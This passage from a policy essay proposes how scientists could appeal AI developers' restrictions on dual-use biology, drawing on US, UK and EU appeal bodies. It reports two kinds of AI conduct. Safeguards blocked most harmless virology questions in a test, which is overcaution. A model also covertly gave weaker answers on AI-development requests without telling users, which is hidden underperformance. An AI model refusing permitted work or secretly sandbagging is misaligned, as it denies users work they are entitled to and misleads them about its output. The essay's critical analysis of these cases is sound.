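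Threat intelligence often belongs to a government, and a developer may have no right to share it, but the general claim about the threat can still be public. For example, Anthropic cited a published US assessment of other countries' weapons programmes when it defended its biology block.

Protecting commercial information is the weakest reason for secrecy, because revealing it may embarrass a company or help a competitor but does not help anyone build a weapon. If a developer blocks a subject partly to avoid delaying a launch, the people it blocks should be able to read that this was a reason.

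One document can contain all four kinds of secret, so a developer could use a single dangerous paragraph to justify hiding twenty pages. A panel could prevent this by requiring the developer to label each passage with the kind of secret it contains.

### The US classification appeals panel

The US government already lets outsiders appeal decisions to keep information classified. President Clinton created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel in 1995, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, handles its administration. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can appoint a member who votes only on the CIA's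 own material.

ISOO (2026) restated the procedure in August. For a historian who wants an old document, it works as follows:

1. She asks the agency that controls the document to review it for release.
2. If the agency refuses, she appeals within the agency.
3. She can go to the panel if the agency rejects that appeal or leaves it unanswered for 180 days. She can also go there if the agency hasn't answered her original request within a year.
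4. The panel's staff notify the agency, which has 60 days to send the material or explain the delay.
5. Officials from the members' agencies discuss the document, and the members vote.
6. If the panel votes for release, the head of the agency has 60 days to appeal to the President.

Because every member is a government official, the panel is not independent of government. But the members decide by majority, so they can overrule an agency, and they often do. The table gives outcomes from ISOO's annual report and from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

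| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

Between 1996 and 2019 the panel released at least part of three-quarters of the documents it reviewed. This rate doesn't measure how often agencies classify documents wrongly, because researchers choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents are decades old. For example, one set that the panel released in full in 2024 concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961. An AI panel should expect to release less, because a diplomatic secret usually becomes less dangerous with age, whereas a method for making a pathogen more harmful may stay dangerous until someone develops a defence.

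Officials with full access to secrets have overruled other officials. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits the panel with a good reputation for fairness, but finds that its example has not appreciably changed how some agencies behave.

The panel's main failure is delay. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and about 1,200 were waiting in 2024. That year it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones. At that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. In August 2026 it released 38 Justice Department documents in an appeal that, judging by its number, dates from 2008. The August rules let the panel send cases back to an agency that never answered, but the agency then gets up to another year.

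Few people have the patience for this process, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates it. Between 2015 and 2019, the three appellants who received the most decisions got rulings on 412 documents. The panel may move a first-time appellant ahead of a regular one, and an AI panel could do the same for scientists without a large institution behind them.

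Several of the panel's rules would suit AI restrictions. Under its bylaws, which CustomsMobile reproduces, everyone involved must try to keep classified details out of the appeal file, and the disputed information stays classified until the final decision. An AI developer could likewise keep a block on dual-use information in place during an appeal. Agencies must also update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings. Similarly, a developer that loses an appeal could correct its classifier's rules rather than just answer the one question.

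The panel can also reduce how much is kept secret without releasing everything. In 2024, someone authorised to see classified information at the National Security Agency challenged its classification. The panel upheld the classification but specified how the agency should mark each part. In an AI appeal, reviewers might agree that one detail is dangerous and still order the developer to answer the rest of the question.

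### Special advocates

The National Archives' description of the US panel's process includes no hearing for the person who appealed. British courts give people in a similar position somewhat more help. In closed material procedures, a judge can rely on evidence that one side is not allowed to see, but a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads it and argues on that side's behalf.

According to the Court of Appeal's *Al Rawi v Secret Service* (2010), the advocate challenges the government's case for secrecy and, if the evidence stays secret, protects the excluded person's interests as well as she can. Under *Disclosure of sensitive material*, Part 2 of the Justice and Security Act 2013, a government law officer appoints her and, unlike an ordinary lawyer, she is not responsible to the person she represents.

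In the early 2000s, some terrorism suspects refused to deal with their advocates because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers detaining the suspects. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended that people excluded from closed hearings choose their advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers. The High Court judge Chamberlain (2026) notes in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that excluded people have almost always chosen their advocate since. A scientist appealing against a developer's block should have the same choice, because the scientist may also distrust an advocate appointed by the developer's advisers.

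Critics object most to the limits on communication. *Closed material procedures in English family* (2017) explains that once the advocate has seen the secret evidence, she cannot take further instructions from the person she represents. Suppose a secret statement places him in a particular city on a certain day. He may have a passport stamp from another country that day, but she can't ask him where he was in case the question reveals the statement. She can ask the court for permission to communicate with him, but the government can object.

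In the UK Human Rights Blog's *Should more trials be held in secret?* (2011), a special advocate writes that this rule matters little when the excluded person knows nothing about the subject of the secret evidence. But a blocked scientist may know more about her virus than anyone at the developer, and could explain why a supposedly dangerous method doesn't work or which hospitals use it every day.

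An AI panel could reduce the problem by sending every appellant the same detailed questionnaire before the advocate sees any secret material. The questions could cover what the answer is for, who else does this work, what has already been published and what harm the delay causes. If the advocate later had another question, the panel's chair could check it and send it with several routine ones, so that the appellant could not tell which one mattered. The advocate should also be a scientist from the same field, or have help from one, since a lawyer might not recognise a weak biological argument.

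Advocates also need staff and time. Twenty-five of them, including most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government fixed defects in the system (UK Human Rights Blog, *Secret Justice*, 2024). McCullough, an experienced special advocate quoted by the Law Gazette, complained that poor support was making a structurally unfair system even more unfair.

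A body that does its own investigating may need advocates less. In November 2025 the chair of the inquiry into the Omagh bombing refused to allow advocates in its closed hearings, finding them neither necessary nor desirable. Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* covers the court challenge that followed. An AI panel with its own biologists could work more like an inquiry than a trial, but an appellant would probably trust it more if someone at the hearing were assigned to argue her side.

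### Sending details only to those who need them

Judges and appeals panels see secrets in order to rule on them. Officials in the bird flu dispute had the harder task of sending the withheld methods only to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, and they failed.

Such a system needs a rule about who qualifies, someone to check applicants in many countries, permission under export laws, and a way to stop recipients from forwarding the file. The last may be the hardest, because a methods section is short and easy to copy.

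Unlike the flu officials, AI developers can answer a verified scientist through their own servers, record what she asks and end her access if she misuses it. She can still forward an answer, but whoever receives it can't ask the unrestricted model a follow-up question. Deciding who qualifies is still as difficult as it was in 2012, and the existing access programmes largely avoid the problem by accepting only institutions.

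The botulinum toxin papers of 2013 were an easier case, because the authors withheld only the genetic sequence, and only until a treatment existed. Readers could still learn that the toxin had been found and judge the rest of the research. Researchers later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. When an AI panel upholds a block, it could similarly name an event, such as the approval of a vaccine, that would require the developer to reconsider.

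### A ruling in three versions

A panel could issue each contested ruling in three versions: public reasons, fuller reasons for the appellant, and a complete record for vetted reviewers. British courts already issue some rulings in two versions, one open and one closed (secret). In the year to June 2025, they gave six open and five closed judgments on the substance of cases that used closed material procedures, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Three cases had one of each. In the *Al-Libi* ruling, the judge, Chamberlain, considered both secret and open evidence but put all his conclusions in the open judgment.

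The reviewers would write the complete record first, then cut it to make the other versions. This would make it harder to give the public a different explanation from the one that persuaded the panel. The complete record would contain the question, the classifier's score and rules, the developer's evidence, the arguments on both sides, and a reason for each cut.

The appellant's version could discuss anything she had submitted, because she already knows it. It should also tell her what further evidence might change the result. The panel would have to assume she might publish this version, so apart from her own material it should contain nothing that would be dangerous in public.

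The public version of the panel's reasons would state the general subject, the rule, the outcome, the vote, the kinds of secret information withheld and a date for reconsidering the restriction. No version could give a false reason. If the panel could not disclose what decided the case, it would have to say so.

The developer could object to a proposed disclosure within, say, 14 days. A second group of vetted reviewers would then decide, because a developer with the final word could remove any criticism by calling it dangerous.

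In an invented example, a veterinary scientist in Kenya studies a goat virus. She gives an AI model a published paper and asks why a diagnostic test misses some infected animals and how to carry out a certain laboratory procedure. The safeguards block both questions. A five-member panel orders the developer to answer the question about the test but upholds the block on the question about the procedure.

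| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Public | The safeguards wrongly blocked a question about diagnosing an animal disease. They correctly blocked one about a laboratory procedure, under the rule on dual-use methods. The vote on the procedure was four to one. The panel withheld hazardous science and details of the safeguard, and will review the restriction in a year. |
| Appellant | The attached paper, rather than her wording, caused the block on the diagnostic question. The procedure she named has uses beyond goat viruses. The panel would reconsider if she showed that her biosafety committee had approved the project and that safer methods did not work on her samples. |
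| Complete record | Both questions and the paper, the classifier's scores, the developer's tests of how much the model helps with the procedure, two outside virologists' opinions, the full dissent, and the reason for each cut. |

The scientist gets an answer to one question and learns how to strengthen her case on the other. Telling her that the paper caused the block reveals little about the safeguard, because Anthropic already warns users that attached files can trigger one. Readers of the public version learn that an expert disagreed about the procedure, but not what the procedure was.

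Writing three versions for every appeal would take too long. Most false positives need only an answer and a sentence of explanation. The panel could reserve all three versions for disputes over dual-use topics, particularly those where one ruling would settle many similar questions.

### Nationality, dependence and hidden mistakes

Vetting could leave the panel with too few nationalities. Governments generally give security clearance only to their own citizens, so a panel for a US developer might consist mostly of Americans, even when the appellant worked in Kenya or Taiwan. But only government intelligence requires government clearance. For the other three kinds of secret, the panel could check its members' identities and conflicts of interest itself and have them sign confidentiality agreements. The group that the World Health Organization brought to Geneva in 2012 read both bird flu papers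 in full under tight security.

If a case depended on government intelligence, two members with security clearance could read it and tell the others only whether it supported the developer's claim. The others would have to trust them, and the public version should mention this. Export controls might still prevent foreign reviewers from seeing some of the science. A panel could meet where the law allows it to share the material, or get a licence before it starts work, but some governments might not agree.

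A more serious objection is that even a vetted reviewer may see only what the developer chooses to show. The *Al-Libi* case illustrates the problem and a partial remedy. The claimant, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, alleges that British intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture. His special advocate, Rachel Toney, had represented another prisoner with similar allegations and still had the secret files from that case. She used them to argue that the government's proposed search for documents was too narrow, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure.

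On 20 January 2026, government staff went to her chambers while she was out, took the files from her safe and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. She had emailed asking them to come another day, but the security officer had already left and did not see the message. Intelligence agency lawyers had discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. Chamberlain found that the agencies' urgency came directly from her use of the files, though he accepted that they had security reasons for wanting the files back and declined to find that they had acted for an improper purpose. The court ordered the return of the files, and the head of the government's legal service apologised for "a collective failure".

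Toney could challenge the government's account because she could compare two cases. Chamberlain also held that advocates need permission from the court, or from whoever supplied the documents, to use secret documents from one case in another. An AI panel's founding rules could give reviewers this permission in advance, along with secure storage that the developer's staff cannot open. The rules should also let reviewers run their own tests on the model, since a developer's summary of its tests could omit those with unfavorable results. Reviewers would still find it hard to detect a document that the developer never mentioned.

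Secrecy can also hide ordinary mistakes. US rules forbid officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. They also forbid classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Those prohibitions would make a good start for an AI developer's rules, but someone has to check compliance. In 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine agency guides to what officials should classify and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

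A developer's private hazard criteria could contain similar mistakes for years. A panel could reduce this risk by always announcing when a block was wrong, even if it withheld the details, and by counting these rulings by subject. Each year, different reviewers could reread a random sample of the withheld passages and publish how many should have been public. If they found that 30 of 100 passages contained nothing dangerous, the panel would know it was withholding too much.

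Mistakes would be hardest to find in knowledge that the developer removed from the model altogether. US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they have a record, and the appeals panel upheld two such refusals by the CIA in 2026, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026*. An AI developer might want to respond the same way to a scientist who asked whether it had filtered her subject out of the training data. It could have a reason to keep the exact list of filtered documents from the public, but reviewers would need to see it.

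## Appeals brought by a scientific field

If a developer blocks virology on purpose, thousands of virologists have the same complaint, and a favourable ruling for one of them does not help the others. In a field challenge, a scientific community contests the whole restriction on its subject. A panel hearing such challenges would need rules on who may speak for the community, which side must prove its case and what the developer has to do if it loses.

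Scientists sometimes get a restriction changed without any panel. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would recognise requests about developing advanced AI models and answer them less effectively, without telling the user. AI researchers protested. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded on his blog. Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction, but it kept it and agreed only to stop hiding it. AI researchers are unusually well placed to complain because many of them know the people who build these models, and toxicologists can't count on the same attention.

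### Dispute bodies under EU law

The closest working system to a field challenge is Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets people and organisations take an online platform's decision about a post or account to an independent dispute body. National regulators have certified about ten of these bodies. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a summary by the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, a body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases. The platform does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court. Users pay little or nothing, while platforms pay a fee for each case.

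Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, covers six social media platforms. It started with a one-time grant from the Oversight Board's trust and now relies on case fees, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within the centre's remit. Decisions took 65 days on average.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
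|---|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre says it disagreed with platforms 59% of the time, but that covers only the 2,907 cases in which it saw the content. The figure also doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because users choose which decisions to dispute. Other counts vary widely. Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50 million abusive decisions by online platforms* gives a reversal rate of 52% in more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for the first half of 2025. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, and in 72.1% of the cases where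 it examined the substance.

Winning an appeal often doesn't change what the company does. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's final treatment of a post matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they are reporting their own organisation's results. But both companies have the same legal duty to engage with dispute settlement bodies in good faith, so the gap suggests that a non-binding system depends heavily on each company's willingness to cooperate.

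Some organisations have used Article 21 to expose a pattern rather than correct one post. Three groups that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 disputes in which the Centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up, and it disagreed with the platforms in 68% of them. The Centre knows of only a handful of these cases in which the platform then carried out its decision. The Centre rules on each post separately and makes no general findings, so even 1,000 rulings could not establish that a platform's filter was failing in a particular language. Hughes (2026), the Centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the rulings are still useful as data. The Centre gave summaries of the three groups' cases to the European Board for Digital Services for its report on systemic risks.

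An AI panel should be able to make the general finding itself, which might also be cheaper. Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* set a fee of €95 per decision, so 1,000 decisions would cost the platforms €95,000. In its *Service Fees*, the Italian dispute body ADR Center charges €500 for a standard decision and up to €1,500 for a complex one, even if the platform ignores the case. There, 1,000 standard decisions would cost €500,000. If five experts each spent ten days on one field challenge at €1,000 a day, their fees would come to €50,000, and the ruling would apply to everyone in the field.

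### Who may speak for virology

Under ADR Center's *ODS Regulation*, anyone who files a claim for somebody else must prove they have the authority to. Nobody could prove this for virology, because virologists have never appointed a representative. A panel would have to instead accept evidence that the challengers know the field and that the restriction affects them.

A learned society, such as the American Society for Microbiology, has elected leaders and a membership list, so a panel can check whom it represents. But a large society covers many subjects, and its leaders may avoid a dispute that could make microbiologists look careless about weapons. A university can document its stalled projects, but if it already has verified access, it has less to gain from a challenge and may not want to annoy a company that can withdraw that access.

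A petition is open to people whom scientific societies and universities overlook, but it is easy to fill with names from outside the field. The panel could require 50 signatories who have worked on the subject in the past five years, from at least ten institutions and five countries. It would need a lower threshold for a toxin that only a few dozen people study.

The panel could accept a challenge from any of these groups, because standing only determines whether the panel will hear the case. Five hundred signatures show that many scientists object to a block, but the panel would still have to judge whether the block is wrong.

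Scientific fields will often be divided over a restriction. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a committee of the US Congress that more than 100 researchers had endorsed targeted security controls on biological data. They did so at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of early genetic engineering. Some biologists would therefore defend a restriction that their colleagues challenge. The panel should announce each challenge publicly and invite evidence from both sides. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a method works, the panel can investigate it. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the panel has to make that judgement itself and explain it, because counting signatures would only show which side had organised better.

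If one group loses an appeal, others in the field should still be able to bring their own. Otherwise a poorly prepared first challenge could shut out a stronger one, to the developer's benefit. The panel could refuse to hear the same arguments again for a year but accept a challenge based on new evidence at any time.

Scientists without an institution, and those in poorer countries, need a way to appeal that does not require membership fees or English. The Slovak group digiQ shows that a small organisation can use a well-designed system. Most of its disputes concerned posts in Slovak, and the Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed. Filing was free, and the Centre accepts posts in most EU languages, although users must fill in its forms in one of seven.

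An AI panel could offer similar help and let independent researchers prove their expertise with publications or references. It should also choose some test cases from people without verified access. The virologist in Taiwan could sign a petition and submit her enterovirus question as an example. Her case would show the panel how the block affects someone with no institutional account, which a case from a large American university could not show.

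### Who has to prove what

Appeals would be fairer if each side had to prove what it is in a position to know. Virologists would first show that the restriction blocks a substantial amount of legitimate work. The developer would then have to show why the danger justifies the block, giving reviewers any secret evidence in confidence. If virologists instead had to prove that the restriction was unjustified, they would nearly always lose, because the developer has most of the evidence about the danger. The developer would also nearly always lose if it had to prove that a disaster would otherwise happen, because no one can prove that about a rare event.

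European dispute bodies have found that a company can easily frustrate such a rule. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the bodies complain that platforms often refuse to engage and send a template reply that mentions neither the post nor the evidence. They argue that a platform must give reasons specific to the case, that one party to a dispute cannot decide which information is relevant, and that a platform's failure to cooperate may count against it. These are the bodies' own positions, which they have asked regulators to confirm.

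An AI panel could adopt all of this except the default ruling. Unblocking a dangerous method because a developer missed a deadline could cause a catastrophe, which wrongly restoring a social media post rarely does. Defaults have also done little for European users. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts to the Centre, but it could review fewer than 150 because the platforms did not supply enough material on the rest. If a developer withheld its evidence, an AI panel could publish that fact and order the developer to open the topic to verified scientists only.

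The panel should also be able to rule on restrictions that have ended. ODS Network describes a user who posted about an election candidate on 25 November. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. It then refused to take part in the dispute because the restriction had expired. An AI developer could similarly lift a block shortly before a hearing and bring it back with the next model.

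The panel also needs a standard of review, which determines how far it accepts the developer's judgement. Appeals Centre Europe decides whether a platform applied its own policies correctly, not whether a post is illegal. HateAid, a German campaign group, submitted only two cases to the Centre because of this limit, according to its report *Rights without reach* (2025). The same standard would make a scientific field's appeal pointless, because the virologists' complaint is about the policy itself.

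The panel could uphold any restriction that a reasonable developer might have chosen, or it could decide the matter afresh. Developers deserve some deference because they have tested their models and can see attempts to misuse them. But they also wrote the restriction and lose little when it blocks research. The panel could decide afresh on the biology and the effect on research, which its members are qualified to judge, and defer more on government intelligence that only one or two of them can read. It should defer less as time passes. A developer launching a model may have to act on a few weeks of tests, but after a year it should have better evidence.

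### Evidence a field could collect

Scientists can most easily measure how often the safeguards block harmless questions. In the June test of Fable 5, they blocked 11 of 15 virology questions. Even if those 15 had been a random sample, the true share could have been between about half and about nine in ten. With 300 questions, the margin of error would be at most six percentage points.

Virologists could take the questions from university courses, published methods and grant applications. Specialists chosen by the panel would remove any that might be hazardous, and the panel would ask the model the rest through an ordinary account. The developer should not know which account is being used, because it could loosen the safeguards for the test.

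A high rate of false positives would be a reason to make the classifier more accurate, but it wouldn't show that the developer should open topics that are blocked deliberately. To decide that, the panel needs to know how much useful work the block prevents. Surveys of scientists are weak evidence, because those most annoyed by the block are the most likely to reply. A developer that was expanding verified access could easily get better evidence by admitting a random half of the approved laboratories immediately and the other half three months later, then comparing how quickly the two groups finished similar tasks. The result would apply only to laboratories that qualify for access, and would probably understate the benefit to people with fewer colleagues to ask.

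Challengers will also argue that the blocked knowledge is already in libraries. But if researchers can easily find it elsewhere, the block also hinders them less, so the panel should ask what the model adds. It could give one group of volunteers the internet and another the internet plus the unrestricted model, then have experts score their written answers on a harmless task that needs similar skills. If the group with the model scored much higher, that would support the developer's case even if every fact was public, because a model can assemble scattered facts and correct a user's mistakes.

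### A worked example

Once the panel has this evidence, it needs a way to compare the danger with the lost research. A simple test is that a restriction is worth its cost if

q × Δp × L > B

Here q is the number of malicious attempts per year, and Δp is how much the unrestricted model would raise each attempt's chance of success. L is the loss from a successful attack, and B is the yearly benefit of the research that the restriction prevents. The numbers below are invented. The two sides agree on everything except Δp.

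| | Developer's case | Virologists' case |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts per year (q) | 2 | 2 |
| Added chance of success (Δp) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Loss from a successful attack (L) | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss prevented per year | $200 million | $20 million |
| Research benefit forgone per year (B) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Ruling | Keep the restriction | Lift it |

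The ruling changes when Δp is 1 in 400,000. The virologists can document B and argue about L, but they cannot see Δp, which depends on the developer's tests and perhaps on secret intelligence. They therefore need reviewers or an advocate who can examine it for them.

Even the developer cannot measure Δp directly. To be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 1 in 400,000, it would have to observe about 1.2 million attempts without a success. In practice it tests how much the model helps with parts of the task and estimates the rest. The panel should ask for each step of that estimate, with a range for each, because small disagreements at several steps can multiply into a tenfold difference.

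The rule on proof can also decide the case. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 25% chance that the developer's figure is right and a 75% chance that the virologists' is. If it accepts the more likely figure, as a civil court might, the virologists win. If it averages the two figures, weighted by probability, Δp is 3.25 in a million and the expected loss is $65 million, so the restriction stays. On these numbers, averaging favours the developer whenever its figure has more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

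Averaging is the better method for catastrophic risks, because a panel that ignored every danger it thought unlikely would eventually ignore a real one. But averaging also gives developers an incentive to make alarming claims. If the panel gave a 1% chance to a Δp of 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone would add $200 million to the expected loss. The panel should therefore give a high estimate no weight unless the developer can support it with evidence.

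Deference could have a similar effect. A panel that upheld any reasonable judgement would keep the restriction if it thought 1 in 100,000 was defensible, even if its own experts preferred the lower figure.

The formula also compares a full block only with no block, although there are options in between. Suppose verified access would keep 90% of the protection and restore 60% of the lost research. On the developer's own figures, it would prevent $180 million of expected loss at a cost of $20 million, a net gain of $160 million, compared with $150 million for the full block. A restriction can therefore pass the test even when a narrower one would be better.

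Some blocked research would make attacks less harmful, for example by producing a vaccine, and B is too low if it leaves out this benefit. Δp is too high if it ignores attackers who would switch to another developer's model. The formula's total in dollars also hides the fact that a few thousand scientists bear most of the burden of the restriction, while the protection is spread across everyone. Finally, a panel that judged each topic separately could approve ten restrictions that together made a whole branch of virology impractical.

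### What the developer can change, and how fast

If the scientists win, the remedy depends on where the developer imposed the restriction. In the table, the time for a classifier comes from Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Layer | What a panel could order | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Verified access | Admit more people or open more topics to them | Days |
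| Safety classifier | Rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier | Weeks |
| Refusal training | Train the model on corrected examples | Weeks to months |
| Unlearning | Return to a saved earlier version, or teach the model the material again | Weeks to months |
| Pretraining data filter | Train the model further on the missing documents, or include them in the next model | Months |

Wider trusted access is the quickest remedy, but it is not always enough. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Anthropic planned to use trusted access to serve the professional researchers whom Fable 5 still blocked after the August revision. Widening it would help a vetted laboratory within days, but would not help the virologist in Taiwan unless the panel also changed who could apply.

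A panel should define success before the developer starts work. It could order the developer to block fewer than 5% of harmless virology questions while still blocking a confidential set of hazardous ones. The panel would then repeat the test with new questions, so that the developer could not tune the classifier to the old ones. Meta has often told its Oversight Board, without providing proof, that it has carried out a recommendation. Repeating the test would give the panel that proof.

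Filtering training data is the hardest restriction to reverse. For example, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model that learns from DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). The model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Other researchers later trained it on some of the missing kind of data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

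Further training can therefore restore at least some of what a filter removes. If virologists challenged a filter, the developer could use this result to point out that the filter weakened the model in the intended area, and the virologists could reply that outsiders had partly undone it. Their reply would be much weaker against a company like Anthropic, which does not let outsiders download its Claude models and retrain them. Evo 2 is also a specialised model, so further training might work differently on a chatbot that learned from text.

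The panel has to review a data filter before training, because further training is slow and expensive. The developer could show the panel the filter's list of subjects and a random sample of the documents it would remove, and the panel could have 30 days to object. If the panel and the developer still disagreed when training was due to start, the developer could set the disputed documents aside and add them at a later stage if the panel ruled for the scientists. This would be safer than including them provisionally, because it is hard to be sure that knowledge has been removed from a trained model.

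### A proposal to classify data in advance

Bloomfield and colleagues want such decisions made even earlier, when scientists first produce the data. They propose sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to the containment levels that laboratories use.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
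|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | No restriction |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access and usage records |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or evade detection | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
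| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening before access, with the strictest monitoring |

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would choose a level, and an institutional or regional committee would check that choice within a guaranteed time. The Board would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists and committees could appeal decisions to an independent body.

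The right of appeal is a response to how NIH controls access to human genetic data. Committees of NIH employees can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. Bloomfield and colleagues write that appealing is difficult or impossible. They want a neutral arbiter who is not hostile to scientists and does not fund them.

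The proposal would give an individual scientist a better appeal than any AI developer now offers. Its benefit to a field is less clear, because it does not describe how a learned society could contest the rules for a whole level. The Board would revisit the rules regularly, and a society could press its case then. Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, recommended in her testimony that the US government reassess its definitions of dangerous AI capabilities in biology at least every six months. With a similar timetable for hazard criteria, scientists would know when they could raise objections and would not have to organise a formal challenge first.

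Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as preliminary, and new evidence could make them stricter as well as looser. They assume that a model needs experimental data on how viruses behave before it can learn the most dangerous skills. But some models already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will survive and reproduce. If that approach works broadly, the sequences in level 1 may be more dangerous than the framework assumes. Virologists who asked a panel to re-examine a restriction would have to accept that the panel might tighten it.

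AI developers could also use the levels as a starting point for their own hazard criteria. The proposal covers new datasets rather than questions to a chatbot, so the fit would be imperfect. But the virologist in Taiwan, who currently has no published list to cite, could at least argue that acidity inside a cell is not one of the properties listed in level 3, and the developer would have to explain why it should count.

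One rule in the proposal would avoid the need for a challenge. The government would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can greatly benefit public health. An AI developer could likewise commit to lifting its restrictions for verified scientists and name in advance the event that would trigger this, such as an emergency declaration by the World Health Organization. An appeal could come too late to help them contain the outbreak, even if it took only 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe.
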